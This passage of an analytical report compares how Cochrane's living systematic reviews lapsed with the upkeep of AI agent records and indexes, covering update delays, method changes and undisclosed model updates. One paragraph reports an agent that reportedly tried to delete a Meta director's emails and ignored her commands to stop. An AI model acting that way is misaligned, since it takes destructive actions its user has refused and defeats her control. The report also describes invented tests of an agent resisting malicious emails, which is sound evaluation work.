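De Silva and colleagues also interviewed six authors, who had worked on 14 of the 25 reviews between them. The authors named several causes, including editorial delay. One described finishing a version quickly, only to find that "by the time it gets published, it's out of date again". The evidence is strongest for this cause because the publication dates support it. Cochrane took no more than three months to publish 18 of the 19 versions submitted before October 2021. It published none of the 13 later versions that quickly, and ten took more than six months. The researchers attribute much of the slowdown to changes in how Cochrane organised its editing.

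Evidence for the other causes comes only from the interviews. When grants ended, some teams carried on with money from their own institutions, and the review became one research task among many. Some retired their reviews. Commitment also faded as the emergency passed, especially among doctors who had to fit the work around seeing patients.

Screening was hardest for the reviews of diagnostic tests, where poor studies increased faster than good ones. One team retired its review because researchers were "just doing the same stuff all over again" and the new studies added nothing useful. Its decision is an example of update fatigue, in which maintainers put in less effort as updates keep coming and seem to matter less.

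Authors also doubted that anyone was reading their reviews. One said her government was largely unaware of her team's living review, and that people treated the reviews as "just another study". The Cochrane Library's lack of status notices made this worse, because readers could not tell that a team had searched if it found nothing important.

The six authors De Silva and colleagues interviewed may give too favourable a picture. Seven of the 15 contact authors they invited never replied, and people who had lost interest in their reviews were presumably less likely to answer. All six interviewees were based in Europe, so the interviews provide little evidence about funding elsewhere. The reviews were also not independent. One contact author was responsible for five of them, so a problem in a single team could have stopped a fifth of the collection.

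### Were the conclusions still right?

Most of the authors admitted that their searches were out of date but believed their conclusions still held. Some added that doctors had stopped using the treatment, so an outdated conclusion would do little harm.

This is a reasonable defence. Shojania and colleagues also counted only material changes, and many of the Cochrane teams had promised updates only when the conclusions changed. De Silva and colleagues did not add the 119 trials to the reviews' meta-analyses, so their study does not show that any conclusion was wrong.

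But there are good reasons to doubt that all the conclusions held. Adding six missing trials to a review of five, all of similar size, would narrow its margin of error by about a third, since √(5/11) is about 0.67. That could turn an uncertain finding into a fairly firm one even if the estimated effect stayed the same. Conclusions also often changed when teams did update. In the latest versions of the 12 updated reviews, authors reported changed conclusions in six and unchanged conclusions in two, and did not say in the other four. These 12 are not a fair sample, because teams are more likely to publish an update when they have something new to report. Still, they show that important changes were common enough to be worth looking for.

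A team has to search to know that nothing important has changed, and this is the weakest point in the authors' reply. An expert who follows the field will probably hear about a large trial but may miss several small ones that matter when taken together.

Readers were in a worse position, because they could not tell a team that was searching and finding nothing important from one that had stopped searching. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the team is still active, and a 30 per cent chance that new evidence has overturned the conclusion. An active team would have published an update in that case, while an inactive one would not. If no update has appeared, the probability that the conclusion is wrong is

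(0.5 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 18%

The probability would be close to zero for a reader who knew that the team was active, and 30 per cent for one who knew that it had stopped. A dated note about the last search, like those the Paxlovid team published, would therefore have been valuable even when the search found nothing.

### Zombie reviews

De Silva and colleagues call a review a "zombie" if it is still labelled as living but nobody maintains it. Seven of the 20 reviews in living mode had gone more than a year without a new version, but some of those teams may still have been searching for new studies, so the number of zombies among them is unknown. Only six of the original 25 reviews had given criteria for leaving living mode, although teams can set these at the start.

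Khamis, Kahale and colleagues (2019), in *Methods of conduct and reporting of living systematic reviews*, proposed that a review should no longer count as living if its authors say so, or if they have not published an update after three times the planned interval. A review with a four-month schedule would lose its status after a year without an update. This test allows teams long delays and is easy for an outsider to apply. However, it does not work for a review that promises updates only when the conclusions change, because such a review has no planned interval. A team can leave it untouched for years without visibly breaking its promise.

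### What the wider surveys found

*The life and death of living systematic reviews* applied the same threshold to reviews published up to April 2021. It covers 76 living reviews across all health topics, 63 per cent of them related to COVID-19. Of the 19 reviews with a planned update interval and at least one update, eight (42 per cent) had gone more than three times that interval since their latest version.

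Natarajan and colleagues describe the 42 per cent as a share of the reviews with a schedule, but the figure leaves out those that never published an update, which may be the worst failures. It is also based on only 19 reviews, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 23 to 64 per cent.

In the same survey, teams that published updates were usually only a little late. The median interval was 1.12 times the planned one, so a team with a three-month schedule would be about eleven days late. Together with the 42 per cent, this suggests that many living reviews keep roughly to schedule for a while and then stop, rather than gradually slowing down. If so, a record of punctual updates is weak evidence that the next one will come.

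*How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive* covers 97 living reviews on COVID-19 published by November 2022. Their authors had updated 34, or 35 per cent, at least once. None had clearly stated that the review was over. Early reviews did much better than later ones:

| First published | Reviews | Updated at least once |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2020 | 9 | 7 (78%) |
| July–December 2020 | 28 | 15 (54%) |
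| January–June 2021 | 22 | 7 (32%) |
| July–December 2021 | 15 | 6 (40%) |
| January–June 2022 | 18 | 3 (17%) |
| July–November 2022 | 5 | 2 (40%) |

The last column adds up to 40 reviews rather than the stated 34, so the overall share may be 41 per cent, but the pattern is clear either way. Older reviews have had more time to be updated, which explains part of the pattern. But even the reviews from the first half of 2021 were at least 16 months old at the time of the count, which was plenty of time for one update, and two-thirds of them had none.

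De Silva and colleagues compare their result with two other counts. They report that *Characteristics of Living Systematic Review for COVID-19* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2022) found an update rate about half of theirs among 64 reviews, which would be roughly a quarter. *Past, Present and Future of Living Systematic Review* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2022) found that 38 per cent of 213 reviews on all topics had been updated.

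The share of living reviews with at least one update ranges from about a quarter to almost half. Some of the difference is due to timing, because a survey done soon after many new reviews are published will include many that are too recent to have been updated. The samples also differ. Cochrane authors had the support of an established organisation, while outside Cochrane anyone could call a review "living".

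The surveys also count different things as updates. Kahale and colleagues, who studied the same 76 reviews as *The life and death of living systematic reviews*, found that 138 of the 184 updates were partial reports. De Silva and colleagues counted only new published versions of Cochrane reviews, so a note in the version history about a monthly search would not count. The same work could therefore make a team appear active in one survey and inactive in another.

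The best measure of failure would be how many teams didn't update their reviews as often as they had promised, but only two small samples are available. Five of Cochrane's six COVID-19 reviews with fixed schedules missed them, as did eight of 19 reviews in the wider survey. The survey's rate is lower at least partly because it counted a review as a failure only if it was very late.

A later survey has not settled the question. According to Natarajan and colleagues, it covers 168 living reviews, 92 of them new, which take very different approaches to the timing of updates. The other 76 come from the original survey, so the total counts reviews that have used the label, and some of them may have been inactive for years. The survey has also fallen behind schedule. Khamis and colleagues planned to update it every six months, but its main results came out in 2023 and the version with 168 reviews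 in 2025.

### How much was due to the pandemic?

Teams started the COVID-19 reviews quickly, studies arrived in enormous numbers, and then the urgency disappeared. De Silva and colleagues think more teams started living reviews and then left them in living mode than would have in normal times. A review of a chronic disease, with steady demand and a predictable flow of trials, might do better.

Cochrane's slow editing and lack of status notices are more likely to affect reviews on other topics, because they are properties of the organisation and its website. The pilot teams that Millard and colleagues interviewed before the pandemic had already complained about workload and publication delays. A sudden loss of interest, like the one when COVID-19 became less urgent, is probably less likely on other topics. The Australian taskforce and the Pan American Health Organization kept updating for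 about three years, so the pandemic did not make failure inevitable.

Cochrane's COVID-19 reviews were updated far less often than living reviews should be, but they still did better than ordinary reviews. Fifty-two per cent had no update, compared with 63 per cent of the intervention reviews in *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)*, and the median time to an update was about 13 months rather than 57. The comparison is rough, because COVID-19 produced far more trials than most subjects, and these studies did not compare living and ordinary reviews of the same question. They also did not measure whether any patient received worse treatment because a review was out of date.

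### A review that changed its measuring tool

Even a team that keeps publishing can leave readers unsure what has changed. In Cochrane's *Living Systematic Review*, an interview about a review of drugs for psoriasis, a chronic skin disease, two members of the review team promised monthly searches and a new analysis every three months. The review then included 140 studies. The August 2025 version, *Systemic pharmacological treatments for chronic plaque psoriasis* (Sbidian, Chaimani and colleagues, 2025), included 204, but its searches ended in July 2024, so the evidence was about 13 months old on publication.

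The team had also replaced its tool for judging the risk of bias. The previous version reported one overall judgement for each trial. With the new tool, RoB 2, reviewers judge each outcome separately, because a trial can measure one outcome well and another badly. The two main outcomes were serious adverse events and clear or almost clear skin, defined as an improvement of at least 90 per cent on a standard score.

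| Risk of bias | Previous version, whole trial | 2025 version, clear skin | 2025 version, serious adverse events |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 65 of 179 (36%) | 51 of 165 (31%) | 94 of 169 (56%) |
| Unclear, or some concerns | 24 (13%) | 56 (34%) | 53 (31%) |
| Low | 90 (50%) | 58 (35%) | 22 (13%) |

The 2025 version also included new trials, so the table combines their effect with that of the change of tool. Natarajan and colleagues cite a case study by Guelimi and colleagues (2026) that isolates the effect of the tool by comparing the old and new judgements. The risk-of-bias category changed for 45 per cent of the trials assessed for clear skin and 60 per cent of those assessed for serious adverse events. These changes had a modest effect on the estimates of how well the drugs worked and a larger effect on the estimates of harm. Agreement between raters was only fair to moderate, so some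 of the reclassification may reflect differences in judgement.

Adopting a tool that separates the outcomes was reasonable, especially since the evidence on harms turned out to be much weaker. But the change makes the versions hard to compare. *What are the benefits and risks of systemic treatments for psoriasis?*, Cochrane Skin's announcement of the previous version, described the evidence for infliximab, bimekizumab, ixekizumab and risankizumab as high-confidence. In the 2025 version, only bimekizumab keeps that rating, and the evidence for the other three is rated moderate-certainty. A doctor could easily conclude that new trials had cast doubt on those three drugs, but at least some of the change may come from stricter judgements of old trials.

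In June 2026, the public summary of the new version on Cochrane's website, *Which medicines, taken by mouth or injected, work best*, still had the previous version's text under "Main results". It gave the number of trials as 204 in one place and 179 in another. The conclusions rated the evidence for infliximab, ixekizumab and risankizumab as moderate-certainty, but a doctor who read only the main results would have seen the old rating of high certainty for all three.

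## Which failures would carry over to agent records?

The problems that stopped many living reviews could also affect agent records, but the evidence for this varies by failure. In the table, "observed" means the failure has already happened to maintained AI documentation. "Likely" means the cause is present in AI and related evidence supports the prediction. "Speculative" means the prediction rests only on the analogy with medicine.

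| Failure | What goes wrong | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Zombie record | The record is still labelled living, but nobody maintains it | Likely |
| Update fatigue | Maintainers put in less effort as updates keep coming | Likely |
| Alert fatigue | Readers ignore notices after too many that did not matter | Likely |
| Record drift | The agent changes and the record does not | Observed |
| Method drift | New tests or criteria make versions hard to compare | Observed |
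| Approval delay | A finished version waits for somebody to release it | Observed for outside groups, speculative inside companies |
| Self-judged changes | A developer decides whether its own change is material | Likely |
| Confidential evidence | The most useful findings never reach the record | Observed |
| Unchecked date | A new date appears on text that nobody has checked | Observed, in a minor case |

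### Missed schedules and zombie records

Nobody seems to have surveyed how many agent records have been abandoned. The closest evidence comes from public databases and indexes of AI risks, incidents and companies. These don't track individual agents, but they need the same steady upkeep, and their publication dates are public.

The team behind the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of published AI risks, said in *Repository Updates* (2024) that it intended to share an update every quarter of 2025. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm from AI, and its staff summarise new entries in regular roundups. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) score AI companies on how much they disclose and describe the index as an annual effort.

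| Resource | Schedule | What the team published | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Quarterly in 2025 | August and December 2024, April and December 2025 | 8 months |
| AI Incident Database, roundups | Monthly at first | Mostly monthly until mid-2024, then every two months, and every three since November 2025 | Nearly 7 months |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Yearly | October 2023, May 2024, December 2025 | 19 months |

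All three teams fell behind schedule, but none has abandoned its resource. The incident database had reached entry number 1828 by mid-November 2026. The seven-month gap from July 2023 to February 2024 was only in its roundups, and editors may have kept adding incidents throughout. The transparency index was late partly because its third edition took a year to produce.

The risk repository is the most ambiguous case. It received two updates in 2025, half the intended number. The MIT AI Risk Initiative runs the repository, and in August 2026 its guide to the site listed no version later than December 2025 but still described the datasets as living. The team was working on other projects, and had updated a separate map of AI laws and policies in April. People who maintain agent records will face the same temptation, because a new product is usually more interesting than the documentation of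 an old one.

The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts writes for governments, issued two short Key Updates, in October and November 2025, between its full reports of January 2025 and February 2026. A short update on a few topics is easier to finish than a new edition, but the first one still came more than eight months after the January report.

Agent records are likely to stay labelled "living" after updates end, because the work usually tapers off and there is no obvious day to announce that it has stopped. The easiest protection is a label that expires by itself. A record's web page could switch from "living" to "not maintained" unless the keeper renews the label every three months. If a keeper quits without notice at a random moment, the false label would last about six weeks on average and three months at most. Renewal takes a few minutes. The main drawback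 is that a maintained record would be marked "not maintained" whenever its keeper forgets to renew.

### Update fatigue

The incident database's workload has grown while its roundups have become less frequent. Its staff added just over 60 incidents in June and July 2025, or about 30 a month. In later roundups, Atherton reported 108 additions from November 2025 to January 2026, or 36 a month, and 148 from May to July 2026, or 49 a month (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

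This pattern could reflect update fatigue, or a sensible editor with too little time putting new entries ahead of summaries, since readers lose less from a late summary than from a missing entry. The dates alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, so the rating is only "likely".

Funding is a problem here as well. In *Funding the AIID*, McGregor (2026) reports that hosting costs jumped in December 2025 because of heavy traffic, and argues that philanthropic grants are poorly suited to maintaining a project. McGregor founded the database and was asking for sponsors, so he had a reason to stress the difficulty, but the Cochrane authors described similar trouble once their grants ended. The database had more than 400,000 active users in 2025, so its funding problems don't indicate a lack of demand.

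His solution is sponsorship by companies that sell AI safety and compliance services. Sponsors get early access to the database and a direct say in how it develops. This may well be the most realistic source of steady income, but readers will want to know which sponsor asked for which change.

People who supply information can tire too. Of the companies contacted for the transparency index, 74 per cent agreed to submit a report in 2024 but only 30 per cent in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Fatigue is one possible reason, but companies may also have seen little benefit in taking part or disliked the stricter questions.

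One remedy is to make updating the record part of each change. When someone connects a new tool to the office agent, the release software would block the change until they had filled in the affected entries. This would slow releases, and some engineers would write only the minimum needed to pass the check. For outside requests, a developer could publish one structured file that every index can use, as Mamirov and colleagues recommend, instead of answering each questionnaire separately. This saves effort only if the people who run the indexes agree on the fields, which they have not done so far.

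### Alert fatigue

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions, and hospitals have measured the resulting alert fatigue for decades. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research in 2006 and found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. Many of those decisions were probably right, since a doctor who already knows about an interaction doesn't need to act on the warning. But Jessica Ancker and colleagues found in 2017 that primary care clinicians became about 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during the same visit. That drop is hard to explain by the quality of the individual reminders.

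Software developers get similar notices. Most programs depend on other people's code, and automated services propose an update whenever a newer version of that code appears. The developer only has to review and accept it. Samim Mirhosseini and Chris Parnin found in 2017 that projects with such a service upgraded 1.6 times as often as projects without one, but developers accepted only about a third of the proposals. These figures are probably a better guide to agent records than the hospital figures, because the notices concern changes to software and the reader has time to think.

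No comparable measurement exists for notices about agent records, but the incident database gives an idea of the volume. Of the 148 incidents in Atherton's summer roundup, only 11 fall under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, the most relevant category. If the keeper of the office agent's record subscribed to everything, about one notice in 14 would be in that category. Subscribing to it alone would cut the volume to fewer than four notices a month, but the keeper would miss the 27 incidents of scams and impersonation, some of which might matter to an agent that pays invoices.

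A keeper who sends notices faces the same choice. It is better to log every change where readers can find it and to send a notice only when a conclusion has changed. Suppose, using invented figures, that readers open 90 per cent of notices if they get six a year but only 30 per cent if they get sixty. If a filter cuts the number from sixty to six but wrongly holds back 5 per cent of the important notices, readers still open about 86 per cent of the important ones (0.95 × 0.9). The filter would have to hold back more than two-thirds of the important notices before readers were better off without it.

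The drawback is that somebody has to decide what counts as important. If the developer decides, readers have to trust its judgement about its own product.

### Record drift

The evidence for record drift is stronger. The gap between safety reports and deployed models is even wider for chatbots than for the interfaces that programmers use. *Silent Updates* found that none of the seven providers with both kinds of product disclosed which dated model version its chatbot was using. Only Mistral listed chatbot updates in its developer changelog.

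Record-keepers can also cause drift by defining entries too broadly. The 2024 edition of the AI Agent Index grouped all releases of an agent under one entry, along with versions that ran on different models. This was practical for a survey of 67 systems, but the scaffold experiments described earlier show how much scores can differ between models, so an entry that covers two models may not be accurate for either.

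The countermeasures are naming the exact configuration and rerunning fixed tests, and they take up most of the hours budgeted for the office agent. A keeper can check whether they are working by calculating the share of deployed versions that have no changelog entry, a measure that *Silent Updates* proposes for future research. A company can calculate this for its own agent from its release logs. If it deployed twelve configurations in a year and the record describes nine, the share is 25 per cent. An outsider would have to monitor the provider's interface continuously to get the same number.

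### Method drift, and running the old test beside the new one

The AI Agent Index kept its name but changed considerably between its first two editions. The 2024 edition covered 67 systems, most of which specialised in software engineering or in operating a computer. Staufer and colleagues covered 30 in the 2025 edition. They required, among other things, that an agent be usable for general purposes and have many users or an important developer. They left only nine of the earlier fields unchanged and dropped eight. They modified, split or merged others to produce 16 fields, and added 16 new ones.

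The new edition describes itself as a revision rather than a reiteration. If the share of agents with a published safety test differed between the editions, the reason could be a change in the market, in how agents were selected or in how the question was worded.

The transparency index shows how easily such a change can be reported as news. The 2025 edition was the first to change the 100 indicators, and it made several of them stricter. It also scored four companies for the first time, all of them below the average. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, and Stanford HAI's announcement, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), presented this as a fall in openness.

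Leaving out the four newcomers removes about half of the 17-point fall in the average. The 13 companies scored 529 points in total, of which the newcomers contributed 86, so the other nine averaged 49. The comparison is still rough, because the 2024 average includes five companies that the later edition dropped.

How the researchers gathered information also matters. In 2024 every company prepared its own report, but in 2025 the index team had to compile the information for six of the 13, including Mistral, whose score fell by 37 points, the largest drop. Wan and colleagues note that companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher.

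Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Readers can verify a lapse like this even if the scoring changes, which is a good reason for any record to keep the underlying facts as well as the scores.

The remedy for method drift is to run the old test beside the new one for at least one version. Suppose staff replace the office agent's malicious emails with harder ones at the same time as the company changes the model. They run both sets of 400 emails on both versions of the agent, with these invented results:

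| Malicious emails ignored | Old emails | Harder emails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version of the agent | 95% | 82% |
| New version of the agent | 94% | 80% |

If the record contained only the first and last of these figures, the agent would seem to have become 15 points worse. The full table shows that the harder emails account for 13 or 14 of those points. The remaining one or two are within the margin of error for tests of this size, so there is no good evidence that the agent itself has changed.

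Parallel testing takes two extra runs, which take little effort when software does them. If the old version is no longer available, staff can still test the new version on the old emails, and they can learn most of what they need from the fall from 95 to 94 per cent. Indexes could do something similar by scoring a handful of companies or agents under the old criteria. For the transparency index, that would mean answering 100 old questions for each company chosen, which is a lot of work for a team that already needed a year.

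### Approval delay

Cochrane's editors held up finished reviews for months, and outside groups that document AI have similar delays. Wan and colleagues finalised all their scores before one of them joined Google in October 2025, but they didn't publish the index until 9 December, more than five weeks later. At the rate of change assumed for the office agent, the chance of at least one material change in five weeks is about 44 per cent.

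Delay also affects the sources that record-keepers rely on. On 23 February 2026 an agent running on the OpenClaw software reportedly tried to delete the emails of a director at Meta and ignored her commands to stop. This is relevant to the record of any agent with access to a mailbox, but the incident database added it between May and July, at least nine weeks later. Atherton writes that this lag varies considerably, and that editors added some entries only when they worked through older reporting. Several incidents involving agents in late July missed the cutoff for the summer roundup and appeared only in the next one, in November.

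It is much less clear whether approval delays records inside companies, because companies don't publish how long their lawyers and managers take to approve them. Anthropic made at least one update quickly, adding the first changelog entry to its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after publication. Developers tend to publish a system card together with the model, so slow approval of the first version may delay the product as well as the document. Later corrections aren't tied to a launch date, so they seem more likely to be delayed.

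A company could let the keeper publish routine entries, such as a new version name, without approval. For other entries, it could allow, say, five working days for approval, then publish any still unapproved with the label "awaiting approval". The company would occasionally publish a mistake and have to correct it in public.

### When developers judge their own changes

Review authors also decide whether new evidence is important enough for an update, but unlike developers, they have no product release to postpone. The legal rules described earlier leave much of this judgement to the developer, and *Silent Updates* points out that the rules seldom define words such as "material" and "substantial" by a measurable change in behaviour. The European Commission's guidelines include a threshold based on computing power, but it applies mainly to further training, and a new tool or system prompt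 would not reach it.

None of this proves that a developer has misjudged a change on purpose, but developers have a clear incentive to do so. An outsider who sees only the published updates cannot find the changes that a developer wrongly dismissed.

The best countermeasure is to log each decision not to update, with the reason, and have somebody independent check a sample. Suppose a developer dismisses 200 changes in a year as immaterial and is wrong about ten of them. An assessor who examines 30 at random has about an 81 per cent chance of finding at least one of those mistakes. At 15 minutes each, the checks take less than eight hours a year. Because the assessor needs access to internal information, the embedded teams at Anthropic and OpenAI are better placed to do this than academics.

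Numerical thresholds would also help, but developers can learn to stay just below them. To make this harder, *Silent Updates* suggests rotating the test questions or giving qualified outsiders questions the provider has never seen.

### Evidence that stays confidential

Some medical trials are never published, but reviewers can often learn from trial registers that they took place. AI has no equivalent register for safety tests. The missing entries in the AI Agent Index, most of them about safety, show how little outsiders can find.

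In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) writes that he had expected companies to share incident data with one another and with the public, but after eight years this has not happened as he hoped. He thinks the main obstacle is liability. If a company writes down how its product hurt somebody, the victim's lawyers may later obtain the document. Courts have become more willing to treat software as a defective product. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and about two thousand similar lawsuits were awaiting the outcome.

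McGregor bases this argument on long experience and many conversations rather than measurement, and companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. But if McGregor is right, careful record-keeping carries a penalty that review authors never faced, because the companies that understand their failures best have the most to lose by describing them.

He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. That might make the product safer but leave the public record nearly as empty as before. Readers of the office agent's record would learn that payments in instalments now need approval, but not that the agent once paid a fraudster in five instalments.

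A register of tests would be a partial remedy. Developers would list each safety test before running it, with its date and subject, and could mark the result as confidential. Readers would then at least know that a result exists. Few developers are likely to volunteer, though, because the list would reveal some of their plans and opposing lawyers could use it to decide what to ask for.

### A fresh date on an unchecked record

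A label that its keeper must renew protects against abandoned records, but a busy keeper may click "renew" without checking the record. The new date then misleads readers more than an old one would, because they take it as proof of a check.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) contains a harmless example. It reports that version 4 brings the database to over 1,700 risks, but a standard project description further down gives over 1,600 risks from 65 frameworks. The version history on the same page adds up to 74 frameworks, and 65 was the total after the previous version. Somebody evidently reused the old description in the new announcement. The Cochrane summary of psoriasis drugs had the same fault, with old results beside new conclusions, and the consequences were more serious.

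Software should therefore set the date only when somebody completes a check of that field. To stop people from confirming a field without checking it, the form can hide the old value and ask for the current one. A person who has to type the payment limit must look it up, and the software can flag any answer that differs from the record. At two minutes a field, checking the 14 fields in the office agent's record takes about half an hour. This method works poorly for judgements such as "acceptable for payments", which a checker can copy out without thinking again.

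### Why agent records might be easier to maintain

Agent records do have some advantages over living systematic reviews. Some AI developers now have legal duties to update their documents, while a review team that misses its schedule breaks no law and loses little. The keeper of an agent record can also order a new test and have the result the next day, instead of waiting years for other people's trials as a review team has to.

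Automated scoring has also made documentation easy to examine, and Mamirov and colleagues suggest that providers use these scores to find gaps in their own documentation as they write it. Release software can block a new version that lacks the required evidence, as in some of the systems that Nirujan and colleagues reviewed.

The company that runs an agent also has a direct interest in an accurate record, since it bears the loss when the agent pays a false invoice. This interest grows with the size of the possible losses. If staff time costs €50 an hour, the 24 hours a month in the earlier budget cost €1,200. Five fraudulent payments of €200 cost €1,000, so a company that thought only of its own losses might reasonably let the record lapse. With an automatic limit of €5,000, five fraudulent payments at the limit would cost €25,000, far more than the upkeep. Losses that fall on others, such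 as suppliers whose bank details leak, don't enter this calculation unless the law or a contract makes the company pay.

There is little evidence on legal duties. Wan and colleagues found that signatories of the EU Code of Practice scored slightly higher for transparency than other companies. But companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign, and the difference came mostly from disclosures about how people may use the models. The number of companies willing to submit reports also fell in the year the code appeared, which hardly suggests a general move towards openness.

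Cheap testing has limits too. Outsiders may not be allowed to do it, because many providers' terms restrict benchmarking. *Silent Updates* says that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models in July 2025 under a clause on competing products, with benchmarking reportedly among the concerns. It proposes legal protection for good-faith tests in the public interest. Even when a test costs almost nothing to run, somebody has to interpret the results. Nirujan and colleagues found that existing tools rarely connect signals from a running system to the people responsible and to the evidence auditors need.

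The optimistic case is therefore most convincing for a company that keeps the record of its own agent, controls the changes and would suffer the consequences of a serious mistake. It is least convincing for public records kept by outsiders, who depend on grants and on whatever developers choose to disclose. They face roughly the same problems as living review teams, but their subject changes faster.
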